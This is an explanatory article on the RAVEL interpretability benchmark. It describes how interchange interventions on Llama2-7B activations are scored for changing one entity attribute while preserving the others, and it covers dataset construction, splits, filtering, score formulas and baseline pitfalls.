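# Benchmarks that test whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone

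## What the benchmark tests

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Many of its methods aim to find the part of a language model's internal state that carries one particular piece of information. A few benchmarks check whether that part carries only that information. The main one is RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models). It uses entities, which are things a model knows about, and attributes, which are properties with a value for each entity. For the entity Paris, the attribute "continent" has the value "Europe" and "language" has the value "French".

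*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the test with two cities. Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", a language model normally answers "Europe". The experimenter runs the prompt again and, partway through, replaces part of the model's internal state with the values that part takes when the model processes a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes to "Asia", this is evidence that the replaced part encodes the continent. The experimenter then makes the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should stay "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the part also encodes the language, so "continent" is the wrong label for it.

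### Inside the model

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama2-7B, the Meta model on which Huang and colleagues ran their experiments, receives "Paris" in fragments, the last of which is "is". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers then revise in turn. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation, and each number in it is the value of one neuron.

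Llama2-7B is a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the running vector at each token as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this channel, computes an update and adds it back in. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what the token's own vector holds. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's initial encoding plus all the updates so far.

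This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, since every layer's output has to pass through it. RAVEL's experiments intervene at the last token of the entity's name. By that point the model has processed the whole name, and earlier research suggests that it collects information about the entity there. The country, continent, language and latitude of Paris are then all encoded in the same 4,096 numbers.

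Networks rarely dedicate one neuron to an entity's continent and another to its language, so an attribute usually can't be located by finding a single neuron. Most neurons examined so far are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for every concept. In the residual stream, the architecture also gives no special role to individual numbers, so a concept can just as well lie along a direction that combines many of them.

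For example, suppose an activation has only two neurons. The model reads the continent as 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second, and the language as 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second.

| Activation | First neuron | Second neuron | Continent reading | Language reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tokyo | 2 | 11 | 10 | −5 |
| Paris with Tokyo's first neuron | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
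| Paris with Tokyo's value along the continent direction | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Swapping the first neuron corrupts both the continent and language readings, and the continent reading matches neither city's. Swapping along the continent direction instead also alters both neurons, but it changes the continent reading to Tokyo's and leaves the language reading for Paris unchanged.

A feature is generally any part of an activation that an experimenter picks out. It may be a set of neurons, a direction, a subspace (the space that several directions span) or a set of units in a separate network that re-describes the activation. Barez and colleagues use the word only for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. They also warn that such a structure may be only one of several in which the model represents the concept. In RAVEL, a feature starts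 out as a candidate, and the swaps test how well its label fits.

### Swapping one feature

The Paris and Tokyo example uses an interchange intervention, which needs two prompts. The model has to answer the base prompt ("Paris is in the continent of"), and the source prompt ("Tokyo is a large city") supplies the replacement value. The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and saves the activation at the chosen layer and token. The experimenter then runs the model on the base prompt up to the corresponding point, overwrites the feature with its saved value, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The remaining layers run as usual to produce the answer.

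Many papers call the same operation activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat the two names as synonyms, though some researchers use "patching" more loosely, to include setting an activation to zero. The difference matters because an activation holds many pieces of information at once, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Setting an activation to zero disturbs the model if any of these matters to the answer. Swapping in an activation from the source text "The Louvre is in" is more selective, because it changes only the landmark and leaves the language and the kind of sentence the same.

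Another reason Huang and colleagues take the replacement value from a real prompt is that most values one could write into a network never occur on any input, so the model's reaction to them reveals little about how it normally works. The model does produce the value that a feature takes for Tokyo when it processes a prompt about that city.

Careful choice of prompts cannot isolate a single attribute, however. Paris and Tokyo differ in continent, country, language and longitude, and no pair of real cities would let an experimenter vary one of these at will while holding all the others fixed. The experimenter has to separate the attributes by choosing which feature to change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the partial swap this requires, in which the experimenter replaces the activation's component inside a subspace and leaves the orthogonal component unchanged.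 The hard part is finding a subspace, or some other feature, for which this works.

### Why one test is not enough

Either half of the Paris and Tokyo test is easy to pass on its own, without learning where the model stores the continent. Replacing the entire activation with Tokyo's will often change the continent to "Asia", but it tends to change the language to "Japanese" as well. If the activation is left unchanged, the model will always keep "French", but it will also keep "Europe".

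RAVEL's overall score averages the two halves, so a method that is perfect on one and fails completely on the other scores 50 out of 100. The whole-activation swap, which Huang and colleagues included as a baseline, scored 40.5 on new entities and 39.5 on new sentence templates. An average of 40.5 means that the swap changed the target attribute in at most 81% of cases, presumably because some of the information reaches the answer by other routes. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the city task, reported a similar result for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. In one of its tests, half of the prompts asked for the country and half for the continent or language. Replacing the full vector to change the country gave the right result around half the time or less.

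The opposite failure is clearest on a different task, indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scored swaps of two variables that the small model GPT-2 might use for this. Swapping one of them never changes the correct answer, so doing nothing scored 100%. Every method except the whole-vector swap scored within a point of that, so the score barely distinguished good methods from doing nothing.

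Real features can fail in both ways within a single experiment. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knows. They trained one selector to pick the neurons that hold the country and another to pick those that hold the continent. At the first layer they examined, the country selector picked 89% of the neurons. Swapping these produced the right country in 96% of cases but preserved the continent in only 46%. The continent selector picked 12% of the neurons, and swapping these preserved the country in 97% of cases but produced the right continent in only 48%. A subspace that Chaudhary and Geiger fitted to the same task averaged above 90 in both directions, so the problem lies in using neurons as units, not in how the model stores the two facts.

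### Where RAVEL came from and what it demands

By 2024, researchers had developed several families of methods to get around polysemantic neurons by translating activations into new coordinates in which, ideally, each feature stands for one concept. In theory this gives the methods a large advantage over picking neurons, but Huang and colleagues noted that nobody had compared how well they isolate concepts. Existing tests of model editing did include counterfactual cases ("what if Paris were elsewhere?"). Two of them, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, cover which other facts should change along with an edited one. Huang and colleagues asked instead which facts could be kept from changing.

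Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger presented RAVEL at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok in August 2024. Its data cover five types of entity, including cities and occupations. Its design follows from the requirements that an interpretability method be faithful, causal and generalizable, and that it isolate individual concepts.

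A faithful method represents the model accurately. For example, a method that converts activations into new coordinates and back should return the original activations. Otherwise, the experimenter is studying a degraded version of the model. When Chaudhary and Geiger ran GPT-2 small on activations reconstructed by one publicly available method of this kind, the model correctly answered only about half of the questions about cities that it had answered correctly before.

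A simple classifier can often read an attribute off an activation, but this is not causal evidence, because the model may not use what the classifier reads. Huang and colleagues report classifiers that read the continent of cities outside the training set from layer 7 of Llama2-7B with 96% accuracy. Yet when they used a method of this kind to choose a feature at layer 16 and swapped it, the model's answer changed to the new continent in only 21% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the layers differ, but the gap is wide enough to show why RAVEL scores interventions.

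To count as generalizable, a finding must hold for similar inputs that the model also answers correctly. RAVEL therefore holds back some entities and some sentence templates for testing. It needs both because a method can pass one test and fail the other. The same classifiers predicted longitude with 100% accuracy for familiar cities in new sentences, but with 13% accuracy for new cities. They had learned to identify individual cities and had learned very little about how the model encodes longitude.

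RAVEL was built to test isolation, but a method may fail that test through no fault of its own. Huang and colleagues say that nobody knows in advance how far a model's attributes can be separated. If the model itself ties country to language, a faithful method will fail to separate them. They therefore compare methods on the same model. As long as the methods are faithful, the one that separates more has found more of the model's structure. If no method can separate a pair of attributes, they regard that as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

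### What a high score would be useful for

If a feature scores high for continent, swapping it changes the continent the model gives for a city and leaves the other tested attributes alone. This is better evidence of what the feature does than seeing that it is active when the text mentions Asia. The evidence covers only the tested attributes. RAVEL tests six for cities, and population is not one of them.

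Such a feature would also let an operator edit one fact at run time, without retraining the model. For example, the model could treat Paris as a city in Asia for one answer while still saying that its people speak French. A more practical case comes from RAVEL's data on occupations, which include the gender that a model associates with a job. This association shows in the pronoun the model writes after "The nurse left early because". If a feature encoded only this association, a researcher could use it to measure the bias, or to change the pronoun without changing the nurse's duties and place of work. Huang and colleagues mention bias assessment and steering as possible uses, and add that the same methods could be used to trigger toxic output.

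A high score is not enough for any of this. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may not be able to control a behaviour reliably even after they have identified its mechanism and causally validated it. Other components can compensate for a change, and an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. RAVEL's prompts are also short and tightly controlled. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a plan for a competition on hard reasoning problems, argues that such settings limit how much the benchmark can help researchers understand how frontier models behave.

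## Building the dataset

To run the Paris and Tokyo test thousands of times, an experimenter needs many entities with known attribute values and many prompts that lead a model to output those values, and must keep some of both out of training. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL in four steps: they chose entity types and attributes, wrote prompts, divided entities and prompts into training and test sets, and discarded whatever the target model could not answer correctly.

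### Entity types and attributes

To build RAVEL, Huang and colleagues looked for entity types in existing datasets, including the Relations Dataset and RippleEdits, and favoured types that could have thousands of members. They took the entities and the correct answers from public sources such as the Nobel Prize website, a pronunciation dictionary and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For similar entity types, RAVEL has at least ten times as many entities as the Relations Dataset and RippleEdits, so researchers can train a method on some entities and test it on many others.

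| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 100 |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 60 |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 60 |
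| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, as the isolation half of the test requires.

Huang and colleagues wanted attributes that are related to each other in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but a city in Europe could be in any of dozens of countries. A timezone such as "Europe/Paris" makes the country easy to guess without strictly implying it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers in the same format.

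Each kind of tie between attributes makes them hard to separate for a different reason. If a model infers a city's continent from its country, swapping the country may also change the continent, whichever method chose the feature. A method can't use the type of answer to separate latitude from longitude, because both are numbers describing a city's position. A feature that encoded only that shared description would affect both.

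Attributes also differ in how many values they have. The cities span 6 continents, 158 countries and 317 whole-degree longitudes. Physical objects have two textures, hard and soft, so a random guess is right about half the time. Each of the 986 verbs has a different past tense, definition and pronunciation, so a method can't learn what verbs with the same value have in common.

### Prompts

RAVEL has two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt mentions an entity and leads the model to state one of its attributes. It is made from a template with a gap for the entity's name, so the same template works for every entity of that type. An entity prompt mentions an entity without leading the model to state any attribute.

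| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute prompt, plain | Paris is in the continent of |
| Attribute prompt with a worked example | city to country: Toronto is in Canada. Paris is in |
| Attribute prompt in JSON | [{"city": "Bangkok", "lat": "13.8"}, {"city": "Paris", "lat": " |
| Entity prompt | Tokyo is a large city |

A few-shot prompt includes a worked example that shows what form the answer should take. Without it, a model might give a latitude as a decimal, as degrees north or in a full sentence. The example can show the form without being true. One of RAVEL's templates gives the timezone of Los Angeles as "America/Santiago". Huang and colleagues included JSON, a common format for structured data, because the model's training data may have included facts about entities in that form.

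The wording of a template also affects which answer is correct. Some timezone templates require a name such as "America/Chicago" and others an offset from UTC. For a laureate's gender, the answer may be "male" or "his". Some templates for an object's biological category require "plant" or "animal", while others require "YES" or "NO". Anyone who adds templates has to make sure the stored answer fits each one.

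The entity prompts come from Wikipedia, and the experimenter uses them only as source prompts. They don't query any attribute, so the experimenter can use them to test whether a swap still works when the source prompt doesn't indicate the target attribute.

Such hints can only come from text before the name. Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so its activation at the end of "Paris" depends only on the text up to that point and is the same in "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is in the country of". In a few-shot prompt, however, the example comes before the name and shows what the question will be. In the Wikipedia sentences, the name follows ordinary, varied text instead.

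Each test example pairs a base prompt with a source prompt, and the same pair can test both whether an intervention changes the target attribute and whether it leaves that attribute alone when targeting another. The README in Huang and colleagues' public repository gives a full example. The base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the source is the Wikipedia fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". The record stores two answers, "Canada" and "Japan". If the experimenter replaces the base prompt's country feature with the source's, the correct answer is "Canada". If the experimenter replaces the feature for language or any other attribute, the answer should remain "Japan".

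The fragment in this record seems to come from a sentence about Vancouver Island, not the city. This is harmless here because the text stops at "Vancouver" and the island is also in Canada, but it shows that automatically collected sentences need checking.

### Training and test splits

RAVEL divides its data in two alternative ways. For the Entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 50% of the entities to training, 25% to development (for tuning a method's settings) and 25% to testing, and used the same templates in all three. For the Context split, they divided the templates in the same proportions and used the same entities throughout.

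The gap between familiar and new cities that the linear classifiers showed for longitude recurs, to varying degrees, across the dataset.

| Attribute | Distinct values | Accuracy on new entities | Accuracy on new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (city) | 158 | 78% | 100% |
| Timezone (city) | 267 | 68% | 100% |
| Language (city) | 159 | 60% | 100% |
| Latitude (city) | 122 | 18% | 100% |
| Birth year (laureate) | 145 | 1% | 100% |
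| Past tense (verb) | 986 | 0% | 100% |

A classifier tested on new templates can succeed by memorising individual cities. Even a linear classifier can do this, because the Llama2-7B version of the dataset has only 800 cities and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

The classifier cannot rely on memorised answers when it is tested on new entities, so the 78% for country means that it found something that cities in the same country share. It found very little for latitude, even though Huang and colleagues made the task easier for attributes with very many values, such as numbers, by having the classifier predict only the first token of the answer. The 0% for past tense does not show that the model's activations lack the information, because the correct answer for a new verb is unique to that verb and the classifier had practically no chance to learn it in training.

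Interventions can also fail on the Context split, although these figures might suggest it is the easy one. In the per-attribute results of Huang and colleagues, all seven methods changed a city's language less often with new templates than with new cities. The best method overall, Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS), trains a subspace on both halves of the test. It produced the source city's language in 52% of cases for new cities and 20% for new templates. The order was reversed for the year of a laureate's prize, at 4% for new laureates and 27% for new templates. A method can therefore depend too heavily on particular sentences as well as on particular entities.

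Neither split tests new entities in new templates, so a feature could pass both tests and still fail on that combination. Someone building a new version could add a third test set for this case without writing new material.

### Filtering to what the model knows

If a model has not learned which continent a city is in, an experimenter can't tell whether a swap failed or the model had no value to transfer. Wrong answers also complicate comparisons between methods, which may affect those answers differently. Huang and colleagues therefore ran Llama2-7B on the prompts first. For each entity type, they kept a fixed number of entities with the highest accuracy across all templates, and a fixed number of templates with the highest accuracy across all entities.

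| Entity type | Entities kept | Templates kept | Model's accuracy on what remains | Test pairs (Entity / Context) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 of 3,552 | 90 of 150 | 97.1% | 15,000 / 33,000 |
| Nobel laureate | 600 of 928 | 60 of 100 | 94.3% | 9,000 / 23,000 |
| Verb | 600 of 986 | 40 of 60 | 95.1% | 12,000 / 20,000 |
| Physical object | 400 of 563 | 40 of 60 | 94.3% | 4,000 / 6,000 |
| Occupation | 400 of 799 | 30 of 50 | 96.4% | 10,000 / 16,000 |

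This leaves 2,800 entities. For most attributes, Huang and colleagues compared the model's output directly with the reference answer. They accepted a latitude or longitude within 2 degrees of the true value and allowed different transcriptions of a pronunciation. They checked open-ended answers, such as a verb's definition or an occupation's duties, by hand. An occupation's gender bias has no reference answer, so they checked whether the model chose pronouns consistently across several prompts.

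After filtering, Llama2-7B still gets about 3% of the city prompts wrong, so even an intervention that changes nothing would presumably score slightly below 100% on isolation. *MIB* filters more strictly, dropping every example in which the model answers the base or source prompt incorrectly.

The main drawback of filtering is that the results cover only facts the model reliably gets right. Fewer than a quarter of the cities remain, and they are probably the ones that appear most often in the training text. A feature that works for Paris may not work for a small town whose country the model gets right only some of the time. Filtering the templates narrows the test further, because it removes the phrasings the model handles worst. *MIB* mentions explaining a model's failures as a possible extension, but neither benchmark tests this.

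Filtering also gives each model its own test set. If a method scores 70 on one model and 60 on another, the first model may represent the attributes more separately, or its test set may contain easier cities. To compare models, an experimenter can restrict the test to entities that pass the filter for every model, but including a weak model would leave very few. Chaudhary and Geiger's set for GPT-2 small had only 40 cities. Comparing methods on a single model avoids this problem because every method is tested on the same examples. Huang and colleagues advise building a new version of RAVEL for each new model before choosing a method for that model.

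Published descriptions of RAVEL do not always specify the version. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, describes RAVEL as having 400 to 800 entities and 30 to 90 templates per type, but those numbers are for the filtered Llama2-7B version, which is smaller than the full dataset.

### Making a version for a newer model

The repository links to a notebook that builds a version of the dataset for TinyLlama, a small open model, and other researchers have adapted the data to more recent models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. *MIB* covers both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but keeps only the country, continent and language of cities. Its version has 100,000 training examples, 16,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

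A new model usually comes with a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so names are split differently. RAVEL intervenes only at the last token of the name, so base and source names can have different lengths. The repository's records mark the gap for the name in each template, so the code can find the name in any prompt. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also intervenes only at the name's last token in Llama-3.1-8B.

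The last token of a name is not always the best place to look for an attribute. "Mexico City" ends in a word that many other names share, and in the first few layers the model has had few steps in which to combine that word with "Mexico". Huang and colleagues note that an attribute may be spread over several tokens, and they encourage others to try more positions. *MIB* tests the last token of both the name and the whole prompt.

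Answers can also span several tokens, but the formal definition of RAVEL's scores refers to the token that the model predicts. If an experimenter compares only the first token, "United States" and "United Kingdom" count as the same answer, and these are the two most common birth countries among the Nobel laureates. Most timezone names begin with a continent, so checking only the first token of "Europe/Paris" would largely test the continent again.

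First-token checks are less reliable for numbers, because some tokenizers split numbers into digits. *MIB* reports that Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 do this, while Llama-3.1 treats a numerical answer as one token. On Gemma-2, a first-token check could not distinguish latitude 41 from latitude 47. For its arithmetic task, *MIB* lets the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has digits, then requires an exact match. The same approach would work for latitude and longitude if it allowed for minus signs. RAVEL stores answers as text, so an experimenter can compare complete answers with any tokenizer.

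Pairs of entities with the same value can inflate both halves of the test. Paris and Berlin are both in Europe, so an attempt to give Paris Berlin's continent succeeds even if the intervention does nothing. With six continents, at least one in six random pairs will share a continent, and with two textures, at least half will share a texture. In the isolation half, replacing the entire activation for Paris with the one for Lyon doesn't change the country, continent or language, so the pair can't show whether a feature also carries information about those attributes.

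The README gives no rule for pairs in which both entities have the same value for the target attribute, but the published scores suggest that Huang and colleagues left most of them out. An object's size has four possible values, so at least a quarter of random pairs would match. When Differential Binary Masking, which learns which neurons to swap, targeted size, it preserved the other attributes in 98% of cases, so it changed very little. It produced the source object's size in only 2% of cases, but that figure should have been about 25% or more if matching pairs had been included.

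If the 2-degree tolerance also applies to scoring, pairs of entities with nearly equal values need a rule too. The dataset puts Paris at latitude 49 and Seattle at 48, so either number would count as correct for both cities.

Some places share a name. The original data files use each city's name as the key to its record, so they can hold only one city per name. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, which describes the copy hosted there, lists an extra identifier to tell entities with the same name apart. That copy has 4,137 rows of cities, while the paper has 3,552 cities, and shared names probably account for much of the difference. If two cities called Amsterdam end up on different sides of the Entity split, the one in the test set isn't really new to the method.

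*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) removes any city name that has more than one value for the attribute being tested, such as Amsterdam, which is in both the Netherlands and the United States. It also merges duplicates and keeps training and test cities separate. For each attribute, it uses only the three most common values, with the same number of cities for each, and always takes the alternative answer from a different value. These steps make the test cleaner but limit it to three of the 158 countries.

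The experimenter also has to decide what share of the prompts should be about the target attribute. In *MIB*, half of the base prompts are, so changing the target and preserving the other attributes have equal weight. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trains a feature for language on a mixture with five questions about language for every one about the other five attributes. This favours changing the language over preserving the other attributes, so a feature trained on this mixture is not directly comparable with one trained on a balanced set.

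## Running the intervention and computing the scores

Once an experimenter has the filtered prompts and the base–source pairs, the same routine can test any feature.

1. Choose a layer and a token. RAVEL uses the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation there.
3. Read the feature's value from the saved activation. This is the job of a featurizer, a function that converts an activation into new coordinates and back. The feature consists of some of those coordinates.
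4. Run the model on the base prompt and overwrite the feature with the saved value.
5. Compare the answer with the label, which is the source entity's value if the base prompt asks about the target attribute and the base entity's value otherwise. The scores count how often the two agree.

The correct answer after a swap depends on which prompt supplies the value and which receives it. Stanford NLP's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with sums. Suppose a model works out (1+2)+3, and the experimenter swaps in the first partial sum from (2+3)+4. The model should now answer (2+3)+3, which is 8. If the experimenter instead swaps the first partial sum from (1+2)+3 into (2+3)+4, the model should answer (1+2)+4, which is 7.

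The choice of layer greatly affects the scores. When Huang and colleagues trained country features in Llama2-7B with MDAS, the features from early layers rarely worked on new cities. From layer 8, the features changed the country fairly reliably but preserved the other attributes only about half the time. By layer 16, they preserved them about 80% of the time. In GPT-2 small, however, Chaudhary and Geiger found that even their best subspaces scored lower after layer 7, because the model was already moving information about the city away from the city's token.

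Huang and colleagues tried all 32 layers and chose layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. According to their main text, they report the highest test score across layers. This slightly inflates every method's score, because each method gets many attempts at the same test data. Choosing the layer on the development set avoids the problem. Searching all the layers is practical, since a thousand interventions took 20 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, the 15,000 city pairs of the Entity split take about five minutes per layer.

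### The swap as a formula

When the feature is a linear subspace, the swap fits on one line. If b is the activation from the base prompt and s the activation from the source prompt, then:

new activation = (I − WᵀW) b + WᵀW s

W is a matrix with k rows. Each row is a direction in activation space, so for Llama2-7B it has 4,096 numbers. The rows have unit length and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying W by the source activation s gives k numbers, which measure how far s extends along each direction. These numbers are the feature's value.

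Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and it converts the k numbers back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. WᵀW s is therefore the part of the Tokyo activation that lies inside the subspace. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, so (I − WᵀW) b is the Paris activation with its part inside the subspace removed.

In the two-neuron example from the first section, the continent direction was 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second, so W has the single row (0.6, 0.8). The Tokyo activation (2, 11) has a continent reading of 10, so its part inside the subspace is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). The Paris activation (7, 1) has a reading of 5, so its part inside the subspace is (3, 4), and subtracting that part leaves (4, −3). Adding (4, −3) and (6, 8) gives (10, 5), the activation in the last row of the example's table.

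Other featurizers follow the same pattern. The code template in the README of Huang and colleagues converts both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and converts the result back. The template assumes that converting back recovers the original activation, which is almost exactly true for a rotation. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It recovers the original only approximately, so it alters the base activation even if the experimenter copies nothing.

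### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Let II(F, x, x′) be the model's answer to base prompt x after feature F has taken its value from source prompt x′. Let E be the base entity, E′ the source entity, and A(E) the value of attribute A for E. P is the share of test pairs for which a statement is true. For a feature F that is meant to encode A:

Cause(A) = P( II(F, x, x′) = A(E′) ), over pairs where x asks about A

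Iso(A) = the average, over every other attribute B, of P( II(F, x, x′) = B(E) ), over pairs where x asks about B

Disentangle(A) = ½ × ( Cause(A) + Iso(A) )

An invented example uses a continent feature, with Paris as the base, Tokyo as the source and ten prompts for each of four attributes.

| Prompts about | Answer required after the swap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | 7 of 10 |
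| Country | France | 5 of 10 |
| Language | French | 9 of 10 |
| Latitude | 49 | 10 of 10 |

The Cause score is 70. The Isolation score is the average of 50, 90 and 100, which is 80, and the Disentangle score is 75. Because Isolation averages over attributes, the number of prompts per attribute doesn't affect it. If there were 30 country prompts with 15 correct answers, Isolation would still be 80, but pooling all the prompts would give 34 correct answers out of 50, or 68%.

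The scores don't depend on what the wrong answers were. If the model answered "Japan" in the five failed country prompts, the feature carries the country as well as the continent, whereas nonsense answers mean that the swap damaged the activation. Experimenters can tell which happened by counting how often each of the other attributes takes the source entity's value. Huang and colleagues plot these counts for cities and give the example of a continent feature that also changed the timezone to the source city's in 62% of cases.

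For example, the continent feature that MDAS found on the Entity split has an Isolation score of 92.1 and a Cause score of 69.2, so its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is 80.7. (The detailed tables in Huang and colleagues' paper list Isolation first.) The average Disentangle score over all six city attributes is 73.4. Averaging this with the results for the other four entity types gives 60.1, the figure in the paper's main table. The continent feature's score is among the highest that go into that figure.

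### What trivial interventions score

An intervention that changes nothing leaves the model's answers the same, so its Isolation score is about equal to the model's accuracy and its Cause score is near zero. Its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is therefore about half the model's accuracy. Any useful method should beat this baseline, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that a method is halfway to success. Huang and colleagues don't report the baseline, but it can be estimated from the accuracies they give for Llama2-7B.

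| Entity type | Model's accuracy | Score for doing nothing | MDAS, Entity split |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 97.1 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 94.3 | 47.2 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 95.1 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 94.3 | 47.2 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 96.4 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
| Average | 95.4 | 47.7 | 60.1 |

The floors are approximate because accuracy may differ between attributes, but they still change how the results look. A perfect feature could score about 95, since the model's errors limit both halves. MDAS, the best method, covers about a quarter of the distance from 48 to 95. On verbs, it scores only two points higher than doing nothing.

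Huang and colleagues report full replacement, which swaps the whole activation, as a baseline. It scored 40.5 on the Entity split, well below no intervention. The choice of target attribute makes no difference to this intervention, so Cause and Isolation describe the same set of answers. Cause is the share that match the source entity, and Isolation is the share that match the base entity. The two shares add up to 81%, so about 19% of the answers matched neither entity, while the untouched model is wrong only about 5% of the time. Full replacement therefore breaks some answers as well as transferring others, which makes it too easy a baseline to beat. The sparse autoencoder in the same comparison beat it comfortably on the Context split with 46.8, but was still slightly worse than no intervention.

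For sparse autoencoders the do-nothing floor can be much lower, because the model loses some of its knowledge when the activation passes through the autoencoder. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the model kept 95% of its knowledge of cities with one autoencoder that Chaudhary and Geiger tested and about half with another. An empty swap through the second could score only about 25, plus whatever it gained from pairs in which both cities have the same value. A low score for an autoencoder can therefore reflect poor reconstruction, poor separation of the attributes, or both. Running the empty swap separately shows how much of the loss comes from reconstruction, and Chaudhary and Geiger plot its score with their results.

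A more demanding baseline keeps the method's structure but removes what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some components kept their random initial values throughout training. The fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL, and a version with a random encoder scored 0.63. That gap of about 0.1 is large on a scale where doing nothing scores nearly 0.5, so the paper overstates the case when it calls the scores equivalent. Still, the version with a random encoder achieved most of the trained autoencoders' improvement over doing nothing, probably because the test itself involves some learning. In the version of RAVEL that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the experimenter trains a mask that selects which of the autoencoder's units to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and this training may produce a useful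 mask even when the units are random.

### Pairs that share a value

All these floors rise if the test set includes pairs in which both entities have the same value. If a fraction p of the pairs share a continent, an intervention that does nothing has a Cause score of p times the model's accuracy instead of zero, because the original answer is also the correct one for those pairs. With six equally common continents, p is one in six, and the floor for continent rises from 48.6 to about 57. For texture, which has only two values, it rises from about 47 to at least 71. Matches are more frequent when some values are more common than others, so the real floors would be higher. For full replacement, these pairs raise the Isolation score instead.

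The low Cause score for object size already suggested that Huang and colleagues removed most matching pairs. But the score definitions don't require this, and the public files contain no finished pairs, so anyone who builds a new version has to decide again whether to remove matching pairs.

There is a similar hint in Hugging Face's *mib ravel*, a table of city prompts prepared for *MIB*. In its opening rows, whenever the source prompt asks for a country, the source and base cities are labeled with different countries. Some source-prompt slots are empty, as they would be if a script had discarded matches. This is weak evidence, though, because with 158 countries most random pairs differ anyway.

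Chaudhary and Geiger appear to have kept pairs of cities that share an attribute value. Their 40 cities yield 1,600 pairs for each target, which is 40 times 40, so the set seems to include every combination, even each city paired with itself. This may explain why, in their results for neurons, the continent came out right in just under half of the cases both when they swapped most of the neurons to change the country and when they swapped a few to change the continent. We would expect about this result if a little under half of the pairs share a continent. In that case, the Disentangle scores of 71 and 72 for neurons are roughly what full replacement and doing nothing would score on this test set, and the neurons barely separated country from continent.

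An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by dropping pairs whose two entities have the same value. Each record stores both values, so a single comparison finds these pairs. Dropping them returns the Cause score for doing nothing to zero and also removes pairs that can't reveal a leak from the Isolation test.

### The problem with a plain average

Because the Disentangle score is a plain average of the Isolation and Cause scores, a method that changes very little can still score near 50. On new verbs, MDAS had an average Isolation score of 90.2 and an average Cause score of 8.8, giving a Disentangle score of 49.5. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains a subspace to change the target attribute without also training it to preserve the others, scored 51.3 for Isolation and 52.3 for Cause. Its Disentangle score was only slightly higher, at 51.8.

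One alternative is the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum. It is high only if both scores are high. With it, MDAS drops from 49.5 to 16, while DAS stays at about 52. The scores of the individual features contradict this large lead for DAS.

| Target attribute (new verbs) | MDAS Cause | MDAS Isolation | DAS Cause | DAS Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
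| Definition | 6.5 | 97.6 | 12.0 | 90.3 |
| Past tense | 1.2 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 11.9 |
| Pronunciation | 25.0 | 89.5 | 19.5 | 89.4 |
| Third-person singular | 2.5 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 13.6 |
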